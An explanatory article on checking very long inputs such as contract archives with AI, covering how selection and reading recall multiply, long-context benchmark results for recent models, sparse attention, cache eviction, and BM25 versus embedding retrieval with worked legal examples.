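# Checking very long inputs with AI when passages are selected before reading

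## What does it mean to check an input that is too long to read in full?

Reviewers often have to judge a body of text that nobody has time to read in full, such as the source code of a large program, a company's contracts, or a month of server logs. Usually, a quick first step (a keyword search, a ranking by likely relevance, or a sorting by document type) selects what looks important, a person or an AI model reads that part, and their conclusion is applied to the whole text. The reader has no chance to notice anything the first step leaves out. Lawyers worked this way with keyword searches long before language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, began doing some of the selecting and reading.

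The purchase of a company shows the whole sequence. The seller opens a virtual data room, an online archive of shareholder agreements, leases, loans, employment contracts and regulatory filings. The buyer's lawyers want to know, among other things, which contracts can pass to a new owner only with the other side's consent. Thousands of clauses are irrelevant to that question, but a few could stop the deal. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system still in development that turns the uploaded documents into a draft report. Software first converts the documents to text and records each paragraph's position on the page. A model then assigns each document to one or more of 72 types, which determine the questions the model must answer about it. The model reads long documents in overlapping runs of pages, and a further call merges the results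 into one answer per question. Each answer comes with a quotation, its page number and one of three labels (exact, inferred or not found). Lawyers check the answers and rate the risks, and the report uses only findings they have reviewed. Topics without a finding are left blank.

An empty place can mean that no contract requires consent, or that a contract was assigned the wrong type. In two real German data rooms, of 76 and 73 documents, GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode ranked the correct main type first for 98.1 and 95.2 percent of documents. The smallest model tested, without reasoning, did so for 66.5 and 72.6 percent. The model may still read every page of a misclassified contract, but with the wrong list of questions, which leaves out consent. Lawyers can correct the type, but the interface directs their attention to documents with several plausible types, so they may well miss a confident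 error. An expert compared 41 of the system's answers with reference answers and found all of them right. That is encouraging, but a system with an error rate of 7 percent would pass the same test about one time in twenty, and Hübers and colleagues call the sample too small for a robust estimate.

### Tokens, windows and segments

A language model takes in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one call. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) compares the lengths of some well-known books with the context windows of current models. *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* about 753,000. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and Kimi K2.6 one of 256,000. The largest windows in the comparison, those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.2 and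 GPT 5.6 Sol, hold about one million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*.

A contract archive can be several times larger than the largest context window. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts that run to 9,283 pages, or five or six million tokens if we guess 400 to 500 words a page. Inputs can also become costly to process well before they reach the limit. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three openly available models, each output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. "Long input" therefore covers material that would fill a large part of a context window as well as material that would overflow it. Fitting in the window does not guarantee that a model will read the text reliably.

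A segment is a piece of input that a selection step keeps or discards as a unit. When LEXI sorts a data room, the segment is a whole document. In *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for lawyers who look for model clauses to draft from, it is usually a numbered section or subsection. Its clauses run from 13 to 1,898 words, and those with at least some relevance to a query have a median length of 146 words. A small segment can be separated from the definition that gives it its meaning, while a large one includes a lot of text that the reader doesn't need.

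### Four different tasks

"Check the contracts" can mean at least four things: finding a known fact, finding every instance of something, showing that something is absent, and noticing a problem that nobody named beforehand.

Finding a known fact is the most forgiving of these tasks. If the question is which country's law governs an agreement, the reviewer can stop after finding one passage that answers the question. Many tests of long-input reading have this form. In the best known, "needle in a haystack", the tester hides a sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model for the fact in that sentence.

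The buyer's question about consent, by contrast, requires finding every instance. Forty contracts may need consent, and a reviewer who finds thirty-nine of them has still missed one. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a study of how researchers and lawyers developed AI for legal discovery, traces this distinction to the organisers of a series of public trials of legal search. They called discovery a "high recall task", in contrast to web search, where a few good hits usually satisfy the user. Finding every instance is also harder for current search agents. *ScholarQuest* (2026) tested agents that look for academic papers, and the best of them found on average 40.5 percent of the correct papers when a query had 5 to 25 of them, but only 27.8 percent when it had 151 to 200. Some of that drop may come from the agents' limited search budget rather than from difficulty recognising the papers, but a reviewer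 with a deadline also has to limit how much they search.

To show that something is absent, a reviewer has to check everywhere it could be. A single exclusivity clause disproves the statement "no contract in this file contains an exclusivity clause", and a search that finds none supports the statement only for the text it covered. LEXI's "not found" label likewise applies only to one question about one document. Sometimes the absence is itself the defect, as when a contract lacks the liability cap that such contracts normally have, and a selection step then has no passage to match. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71.2 on a scale where 100 means finding every omission with no false alarms. On code changes, no model scored above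 40.0. When the researchers instead inserted foreign sentences into poems, the three models they retested scored close to 99.5. These models date from early 2025 and their scores are out of date, but the contrast shows that a model's success at spotting inserted text is poor evidence that it can spot missing text. The models could also compare the copy with the original, whereas a lawyer looking for a missing clause has only an expectation of what should be there.

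The last task, noticing a problem that nobody named, is the hardest to fit into any selection scheme, because the scheme needs a criterion and here nobody can state one until the problem is found. LEXI runs only the questions in its catalogue, so a problem outside the catalogue does not even produce a "not found". Lawyers may still notice it in passages the system selected for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to automate locating clauses, but they leave experienced lawyers to judge what those clauses mean for a particular client's business. Many unnamed problems require that judgment, because a clause that is routine for most companies can be ruinous for one buyer.

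### Selection recall and reading recall

Selection divides the input into segments that go to the reader and segments that stay unread, called the discard set. Prevalence is the share of all segments that are relevant, and in contract work it is usually tiny. In *CUAD*, experts marked on average about 10 percent of a contract's text as important to any of 41 questions, or roughly 0.25 percent per question. Prevalence is of the same order of magnitude in *ACORD*, which counts clauses rather than text. Of its 83,368 ratings of how well a clause answered a query about limits on liability, 81,459 were the lowest possible and only 432 were four or five stars. On average, each query had about seven strong clauses among some 1,300.

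When relevant clauses are this rare, accuracy is a useless measure, because a filter that threw away every clause would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The useful measure is selection recall, the share of the relevant segments that the filter keeps. A filter can always raise recall by keeping more segments, but that leaves more to read. The best of the 2021 models tested on *CUAD* gave the lawyer a little over one irrelevant clause for each relevant one when tuned to find 80 percent of the relevant clauses, and between four and five when tuned to find 90 percent.

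Reading recall is the share of the relevant segments shown to a reader that the reader notices and reports. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, expect about 70 percent at most, even from a competent professional, because two equally able teams of reviewers typically agree on no more than about 70 percent of the documents that either team calls relevant. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant rather than from oversight, but the document goes unreported in either case.

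The boundary between selection and reading depends on how the system works, and a good result at one stage can hide a poor one at the next. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) logged the stages separately for a search agent answering 830 questions over about 100,000 documents. When the agent used GPT-5.5, the search engine returned 94.7 percent of the documents needed as evidence. But it returned up to 1,000 documents per query and at first displayed excerpts from only five. The model saw excerpts from 73.6 percent of the evidence documents and opened or cited 58.9 percent. It still answered 83.1 percent of the questions correctly, because an excerpt is often enough and these questions had definite answers. The unopened documents would be a greater concern in a task that required finding every instance.

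### The chance of catching the evidence

For one relevant segment the arithmetic is short. The review catches the segment only if selection keeps it and the reader then notices it. Write *s* for selection recall and *r* for reading recall:

chance of catching one segment = *s* × *r*

With *s* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.95, the product is 0.855, so the two stages together miss about one relevant segment in seven, although each sounds good on its own. Any further stage multiplies the result by its own recall. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) combine a keyword search with 70 percent recall, a machine-learning filter with 80 percent and human reviewers with 75 percent, which gives 42 percent overall. They complain that vendors and commentators report only the filter's recall. Courts can make a similar mistake. Grossman and Cormack note that in a 2013 lawsuit over hip implants,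 a judge concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents", although the estimated recall of the search step was about 60 percent, before any losses in the human review.

The same 0.855 chance of catching a passage leads to different results in different tasks. If a known fact appears in two places and either is enough, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 0.98, provided the two are caught or missed independently. If forty contracts need consent, the review should find about 34 of them, and its chance of finding all forty is about one in five hundred.

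Often, though, no single segment is enough. Suppose a supply contract forbids assignment without consent. The definitions section, many pages earlier, counts a sale of the company as an assignment. A later amendment extends the contract, which would otherwise have expired before the sale. A reviewer who lacks any of the three will get the answer wrong. If the evidence lies in *m* segments, all of them necessary, and selection keeps or loses each one independently, then

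chance of catching the problem = *s*^*m* × *r*

For three segments and the same figures as before, this is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.69. Reading recall is counted only once because it is now the chance that a reader who has all three segments in view puts them together. For that, 0.95 is probably too high. If the reader has to notice each segment separately, the 0.95 also applies three times and the result drops to about 0.63.

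In practice, the parts of a long input are commonly read separately. *ContraVis* (2026), which presents a tool for finding contradictions in contracts, points out that cutting a contract into fixed-size pieces can send related clauses to the model in separate calls. To address this, the tool links paragraphs by their cross-references and meaning. LEXI merges its findings across the parts of one document, but matching amendments to the agreements they amend is still a planned function.

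The formula for a single segment needs no assumption of independence if the reading recall, *r*, is measured on segments that selection kept. Selection tends to keep plainly worded clauses, which are also easy to read, so recall measured on all relevant clauses may underestimate *r*. Recall measured on short, clean test passages may overestimate it for a reader who faces hundreds of near-misses.

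With several segments, independence can again fail in both directions. If selection works by file, three clauses in the same file are kept or dropped together, so the chance of keeping all three is 0.90 rather than the 0.73 that independence gives. If selection has a fixed number of places to fill, one clause can push out another, and the chance can fall as low as 0.70. So if 0.90 is accurate for each segment, assuming independence already gives a figure close to the lowest possible.

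The more serious risk is that 0.90 is an average, and selection may keep some kinds of passage much less often. The clause that forbids assignment contains the words a search would look for, but an amendment that extends the term may not mention assignment at all. If selection keeps such amendments only half the time, the chance of catching the problem is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.38. The average doesn't show this, so someone has to read a sample from the discard set to find out.

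## How reliably do models find evidence when they are given the whole input?

When a model is given the whole input, no evidence is lost by selecting passages beforehand. In the formula for a single segment, *s* is then 1, so the chance of catching the evidence equals the reading recall, *r*, which depends heavily on the task. The best models of 2026 can find a planted passage almost without error in inputs approaching a million tokens. They do much worse when the answer depends on hundreds of passages together, even if the input fills only part of the context window.

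### What the tests measure

Most measurements of how well models read long inputs come from artificial tests, because the tester has to know every correct answer and be able to lengthen the text. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model a question about it, then varies the sentence's position and the text's length to see where the model fails. The question usually repeats some of the sentence's words, so a model can succeed by matching them. Matching words is not enough for a lawyer looking for exclusivity clauses, because a clause may promise to buy "all requirements" from one supplier without using the word "exclusive".

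*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. In one item, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. The score is dated, but the design still matters to reviewers because they rarely know the wording of what they are looking for. The test leaves out questions whose answers are spread across several places in the text.

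OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. In a long artificial conversation, a user makes the same request several times, such as eight requests for a poem on one subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. Matching words can only narrow the search to the eight poems. But the model is still told exactly which passage to find, whereas a reviewer has to judge which passages are relevant.

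Other tests require the model to combine what it finds. GraphWalks gives the model a list of the links in a network and has it find, for example, all the points a given number of steps from a starting point, so missing one link can make the answer wrong. LOFT mixes relevant passages into a large collection of irrelevant ones and gives credit only if the model names all the relevant ones, up to a set number. LOFT is the closest to the buyer's question about consent, although its questions are usually narrower than "which of these contracts could cause trouble?"

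*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers appear nowhere in the text. Six of its twelve tasks require state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. In one, the model receives files from a real software project, followed by the changes programmers made to them, and must give three to five lines as they read at the end. In another, it must identify which two consecutive changes the testers have swapped. A lawyer faces the same kind of problem when working out today's notice period from a contract with five successive amendments.

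Other tests use realistic questions. LongBench v2 has 503 questions about long documents, dialogues and code repositories. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone earns about 25 percent. Testers can't easily lengthen these texts without changing the task, so we can learn little from the scores about the effect of length. None of the tests described here requires a model to notice a problem without being told what to look for.

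Success on one kind of test is a poor guide to success on another. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 26 models on nine tests. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic operations such as lookup and counting but twelfth on applied tasks such as answering questions from documents and understanding code. Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the basic operations and sixth on the applied tasks. The rank correlation between lookup and code was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so lookup scores are little help in choosing a model to review code.

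### Scores of current models by length

Lookup has improved very quickly. The table gives the scores of three OpenAI models on MRCR with eight look-alike passages, in percent.

| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 96.3 |

The first two rows come from CodingFleet, a blog that attributes them to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. The third comes from programmer Simon Willison's notes on the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra. All the figures seem to be OpenAI's own measurements, so they deserve some caution. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

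Other developers' models have been less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 77 percent at 128,000 tokens to 26.3 percent at one million, according to Google figures reported by R&D World. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. But CodingFleet's table gives the later Opus 4.7 a score of 32.2 percent between 512,000 and one million tokens. Different test settings may account for part of the gap between the two Opus versions, but a newer version does not necessarily read long inputs better than the one it replaces.

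In *ATLAS*, an independent comparison of slightly older models, Huang and colleagues tested each model at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. They averaged the scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and over the whole range. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell the least when the longer inputs were included, from 77.1 to 70.5. GPT-5.2's fell from 73.7 to 58.2. Its average for lookup fell from 88.2 to 47.3, and its average on LOFT, the test that requires all the relevant passages, fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Its score for learning a task from examples in the prompt stayed at about 98.

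Some of these drops occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any text that exceeded a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, where it could not have received the whole text. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so it too received truncated inputs at the two greatest lengths. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both poor reading and truncation. Truncation is a crude form of selection, because it keeps the beginning and end of a text whatever they contain.

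*LEAPS*, by Yen and colleagues, tested newer models. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect lookup scores. But the same models often did no better than a simple guessing rule, and sometimes worse, on three state-tracking tasks (following balls under swapped cups, counting coins in piles, and keeping a record of buy and sell orders).

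The decline starts at much shorter lengths. Yen and colleagues express scores as standard deviations above or below the average result across 30 models and six lengths. At 8,000 tokens, the five commercial models scored almost the same on state tracking, between 1.92 and 2.07, so a trial at that length would have missed the differences that appeared later. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.28, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.82 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, while the guessing rules scored −0.40.

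The experiment applies only partly to everyday review because the commercial models answered just 50 questions per task, at medium reasoning effort, and were told not to solve state tracking with code. A reviewer can let a model write a small program that applies each change in turn. This should help when the changes are as regular as software commits, but contract amendments in ordinary prose are harder to process with a program.

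Frontier models also miss more of what they should flag when they classify longer transcripts. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that length affects some models more than others, so the effect needs to be measured for each model.

### Position, look-alikes and the number of facts

The position of evidence in a long input affects how well models use it, as does the input's length. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) showed that models of the time used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end of the input. In the worst cases, a model did worse when the answer was in the middle than when it was given no documents at all.

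The position of evidence in the input still affects how accurately models answer. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on questions that each depended on one supporting sentence. All three were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the text, even though the texts were only 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long. On a separate set of longer documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent at around 20,000. These inputs are short by current standards, and a single commercial lease can easily be longer. Users can put the question at the end of the prompt, where models tend to use it well, but they can't move the evidence there before anyone has found it.

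Similar-looking passages can lower scores more than length does. Yen and colleagues also ran open models on older tests, so tasks can be compared at the same lengths. In the table, "labelled items" is an average of four lookup tests in which a distinct label identifies the value or values to find. "Look-alikes" is the four-passage version of MRCR, and "network" is GraphWalks. Each cell gives the score at 8,000 tokens and then at 128,000.

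| Model | Labelled items | Look-alikes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 91.1 → 62.8 | 75.1 → 42.7 |
| Kimi Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 94.3 → 81.5 | 68.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | 99.8 → 98.5 | 30.4 → 26.7 | 33.4 → 14.0 |

The labelled tests also contain many competing items, so distractors alone can't be the problem. In those tests, a unique label lets the model rule the others out. In MRCR the candidates differ mainly in their order, so the model has to track that order. It also has to reproduce a whole passage, which may lower the score a little further. Contract archives are full of distractors that are similarly hard to tell apart. A company may have signed forty versions of one template, with one changed sentence in the version that matters.

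Reliability also depends heavily on the number of facts needed, because small error rates compound. If a model handles each of 1,000 successive changes correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and any error spoils the result, it reaches the right final state only about 37 percent of the time. Yen and colleagues describe one failed attempt in which a Qwen model wrote out the cup swaps one at a time and reached its output limit at step 817.

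Tasks can also get harder while the length of the input stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and varied the difficulty of the task. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several commercial models did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. A model's score at 128,000 tokens therefore means little unless we know how hard the task was.

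Long inputs also lead models to report things that aren't there. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one was less accurate at the longer length. Most also invented more answers about entities that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4 to 12.4 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 41.7 to 53.9 percent. These are older models, and the best current ones may invent far less. But the result matters to anyone trying to show that something is absent, because a model that invents clauses can make a contract file look complete when it isn't.

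### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is dilution of attention. Attention is the operation by which a model, as it processes one token, draws information from earlier ones. It gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token is relevant, its score exceeds that of every other token by a gap *g*, and there are *n* others. Then

weight of the relevant token = 1 / (1 + *n* × e^(−*g*))

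If the relevant token scores 12 points higher than every other token, it gets about 95 percent of the weight among 8,000 others but only 14 percent among a million. With a gap of 17, its weight among a million rises to about 96 percent. Passages that resemble the right one take more weight from it than unrelated text does, because they score about as high. If seven other passages have the same score as the right one, it gets at most an eighth of the weight at any input length.

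The arithmetic is correct, but a real model has many layers, each with many attention operations, and training can teach it to produce larger gaps. The nearly perfect lookup scores at 512,000 tokens suggest that developers have largely achieved this for passages with distinctive wording. Dilution is a more convincing explanation for the trouble models have with passages that resemble the right one.

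A second explanation is that models are trained on too few long texts. Some results in *LEAPS* support this for lookup. The base version of ProLong, an eight-billion-parameter research model trained specifically on long inputs, scored 95.1 on labelled items at 128,000 tokens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size, scored 54.0, although it had been slightly ahead at 8,000. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that long-text training helps. On state tracking at 128,000 tokens, they were almost equally poor, at −0.43 and −0.45, so training on more long documents is unlikely to fix every problem.

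Models probably fail at state tracking for a separate reason. When Yen and colleagues changed the coin task so that most operations swapped two piles instead of adding or removing a coin, scores at shorter lengths fell by as much as half. A model can tally additions and removals in any order, but the effect of a swap depends on everything that came before it. Near 128,000 tokens, models scored about 60 percent on both versions, below the guessing rule. The researchers also listed the market orders in reverse, and most models' scores barely changed. The reversal should have affected a model that worked through the orders one by one, so the models seem to be doing something less exact.

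Letting models reason longer before they answer helps only up to a point. In *LEAPS*, raising the reasoning allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved results, but the gains then levelled off. The reasoning versions of some open models did worse than the plain models they were built from, often because they reached the output limit. *ATLAS* found results more favourable to reasoning models. When longer inputs were included, eleven of its fifteen reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their overall score, while the models without reasoning lost between 19.8 and 60.5 percent. Different settings may explain some of the disagreement, since *ATLAS* used each provider's recommended configuration and *LEAPS* capped the output. The reasoning models in *ATLAS* also tend to be newer and stronger, so their advantage may have little to do with reasoning itself.

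Models' weakness at finding evidence in the middle of long inputs is well documented but less well explained. Both ends have an advantage because every later token can draw on the first ones, and the most recent tokens are close to where the model writes its answer. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the architecture and how much from training texts that put important things first and last.

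### Selection inside the model

A model may also skip part of an input it has received in full. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Sparse attention reduces this computation by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely adopted version in its V3.2 models in 2025, which uses a small component called the lightning indexer.

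The indexer works in four steps:

1. For the current token, *t*, the model computes several short lists of numbers, the queries *q*, and a weight *w* for each query.
2. Each earlier token, *i*, has one short list of its own, the key *k*(*i*), which describes what the token offers.
3. The indexer multiplies each query with the key, number by number, and adds up the products. It replaces negative results with zero and adds the rest according to their weights:

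 score(*t*, *i*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*, *j*) × max(0, *q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*i*))

4. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores. The main attention operation reads only those.

In a full window of 128K tokens, 2,048 is one token in 64. The indexer still has to score all the earlier tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation than in the main operation. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the weights that full attention would have produced, then trained the whole model with the selection in place. An indexer trained this way is likely to overlook some of the same tokens that full attention overlooks.

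This selection is much more forgiving than a keyword filter that discards files, because the model chooses again in every layer for every token it processes or writes. Suppose there are forty consent clauses of 146 words each, the median length of relevant clauses in *ACORD*. Together they take up almost 7,800 tokens, far too many for one step to draw on directly. But the model can attend to one clause while writing about it and then to the next, and earlier layers may already have passed along some information from tokens that the current step leaves out. The danger is greater with a clause that never scores highly, because nothing in the answer will show that the model passed over it.

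*ATLAS* allows a rough check on how much accuracy is lost by using an indexer, because it tests both DeepSeek-V3.1, which uses full attention, and V3.2, which uses the indexer, without extended reasoning. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, V3.1 scored 50.3 on basic operations and V3.2 scored 51.7, a difference within the margin of error. On applied tasks, V3.1 scored 41.5 and V3.2 scored 37.5, a gap that sampling error alone is unlikely to explain. DeepSeek also changed other parts of the training between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the indexer's effect. It does suggest that any loss in plain lookup is small, and that a lookup test could miss a loss on other tasks.

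Sparse attention is now in common use. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in early 2026, adopted DeepSeek's design. Kimi Linear instead compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory in most of its layers and uses full attention in the rest. It scored highest on look-alikes at 128,000 tokens among the open models that Yen and colleagues tested, so a model can be good at lookup without using full attention in every layer. On state tracking at that length, however, it scored barely above the guessing rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about attention in their flagship models, so outsiders have to judge those models by their behaviour.

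Some serving software saves resources more drastically, by deleting entries from the attention cache. A model normally stores the results of its work on each earlier token in this cache so that it needn't repeat the work for every new token. The cache grows with the input and can take up more memory than a server has to spare. Simple deletion methods keep the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Others keep the entries that have received the most attention so far, or those that the last part of the prompt attends to most.

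Under DeepSeek's scheme, a token that the model ignores at one step is still available at the next, but a deleted cache entry is gone unless the model reads the text again. If the user first asks about liability caps and the software keeps the entries that matter for that question, the passages on assignment may be missing when the user asks about consent. *SCBench* (Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking several questions about the same long text. Methods that limited the size of the cache lost accuracy over repeated questions, while methods that kept the full cache and reduced only the computation performed well. The models in that study are old, but the reason for the loss still applies. A reviewer who plans to ask a dozen questions about one contract file should test the last answer as well as the first, or have the model reread the file for each question.

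## How are passages chosen before anyone reads them?

Methods for choosing passages range from a plain word search to a language model that judges every segment. A word search covers a whole archive in a fraction of a second, but a model that judges every segment has to process the entire text, so it requires the computation that selection was meant to avoid.

The supply contract from the earlier example can show what each method keeps. Suppose that the buyer of the Supplier asks, "Does this purchase need the Customer's consent?" and that the file contains only five segments:

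| Segment | Text |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Neither party may assign this agreement without the other party's prior written consent. |
| Definition | A transfer of control over a party counts as an assignment. |
| Amendment | The expiry date in clause 2 shall now be 31 December 2028. |
| Logo | Consent to use the Customer's logo is valid only if the consent is in writing. |
| Staffing | The Supplier may assign two engineers to the Customer's site. |

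The answer depends on the assignment clause, the definition and the amendment. Without the definition, the purchase doesn't look like an assignment, and without the amendment, the contract seems to expire before the purchase. The logo and staffing clauses are irrelevant.

### Matching words

A keyword search keeps every segment that contains a given word. If the reviewer searches for "assign" or "consent" as whole words, the program keeps the assignment, logo and staffing clauses. It drops the definition, which contains "assignment" but not "assign". A pattern search for any word beginning with "assign" keeps the definition too. Neither search finds the amendment, because it shares no useful word with the question. With both methods, the reviewer can see exactly why the program kept or dropped each segment. But the reviewer has to guess the wording in advance, and a common word can return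 thousands of matches in no useful order.

Word-weighted ranking puts the matches in order. The standard formula is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s. For each search term *t*, let *f* be the number of times the term occurs in the segment, *L* the segment's length in words and *A* the average length of all segments. Then

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*A*))

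where the sum runs over the search terms. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare terms. In a common version, with *N* segments of which *n* contain the term,

IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

The constant *k* controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and *b* controls how much a long segment's score is reduced for its length. Typical values are 1.2 for *k* and 0.75 for *b*.

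Suppose the reviewer enters "assign" and "consent", and the software treats "assignment" as a form of "assign". "Consent" occurs in two of the five segments and gets a weight of 0.88, while "assign" occurs in three and gets 0.54. The assignment clause contains both terms and scores highest, at 1.38. The logo clause comes second at 1.13. It contains "consent" twice, which raises its score from 0.80 but doesn't double it. The staffing clause scores 0.58, and the definition scores 0.56 only because it is one word longer. The amendment scores zero. A reviewer who reads the top three segments will read two irrelevant ones.

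### Comparing meanings

An embedding model can match a question with a passage that uses different words. It converts each text into a vector, a list of often 1,000 or more numbers, and its training pushes the vectors of questions and matching passages towards the same direction. The software embeds all the segments once and stores the results. When a question arrives, it embeds the question, compares that vector with each stored one and sorts the segments by similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

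cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction matters. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine vectors of just three numbers, which stand for change of ownership, permission and everything else. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such tidy meanings.) The question gets (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the segments get these invented values:

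| Segment | BM25 score | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 1.38 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Definition | 0.56 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Logo | 1.13 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Staffing | 0.58 | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |
| Amendment | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The definition now ranks second because "transfer of control" is close in meaning to a purchase, so the top three include two of the three segments the reviewer needs. The amendment still ranks last because a change of date has nothing to do with ownership or permission until someone connects it with the rest of the contract.

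### The limit on what embeddings can return

An embedding has a fixed number of dimensions (numbers in the vector), and this limits which sets of documents a search can return together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the dimensions needed. Take *n* documents, and require that for every possible set of *k* of them, some query scores each member at least 2*γ* higher than any document outside the set. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

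*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

The proof is a packing argument. Two different sets each have a document that the other lacks, so their queries must rank those two documents in opposite orders. For both rankings to have the required gap, the query vectors must be at least 2*γ* apart. Balls of radius *γ* around the queries therefore can't overlap, and they must all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + *γ*, which has room for at most (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d* of them in *d* dimensions.

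Weller and colleagues consider a *γ* of 0.1 roughly typical in practice. At that value, embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for every pair of documents to be retrievable, at least 425 for every set of 100, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search mostly have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and those from the largest research models have about 4,096.

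The bound alone is not alarming for a contract archive, because it requires only 85 dimensions for sets of forty clauses among 10,000, with a smaller *γ* of 0.05. Most of those sets also don't answer any question a lawyer would ask. Weller and colleagues reply that users increasingly combine conditions, such as "novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and each new combination can make another set of documents the right answer.

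They also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Its 1,000 questions take the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in the group. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. The table shows the percentage of correct profiles that each method returned among its top results.

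| Method | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embed | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The last three are ordinary embedding models with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token. To score a document, it finds the most similar document token for each token in the question, then adds up these similarity scores.

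BM25 does well because the questions repeat the exact words of the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89 percent, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9 percent. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

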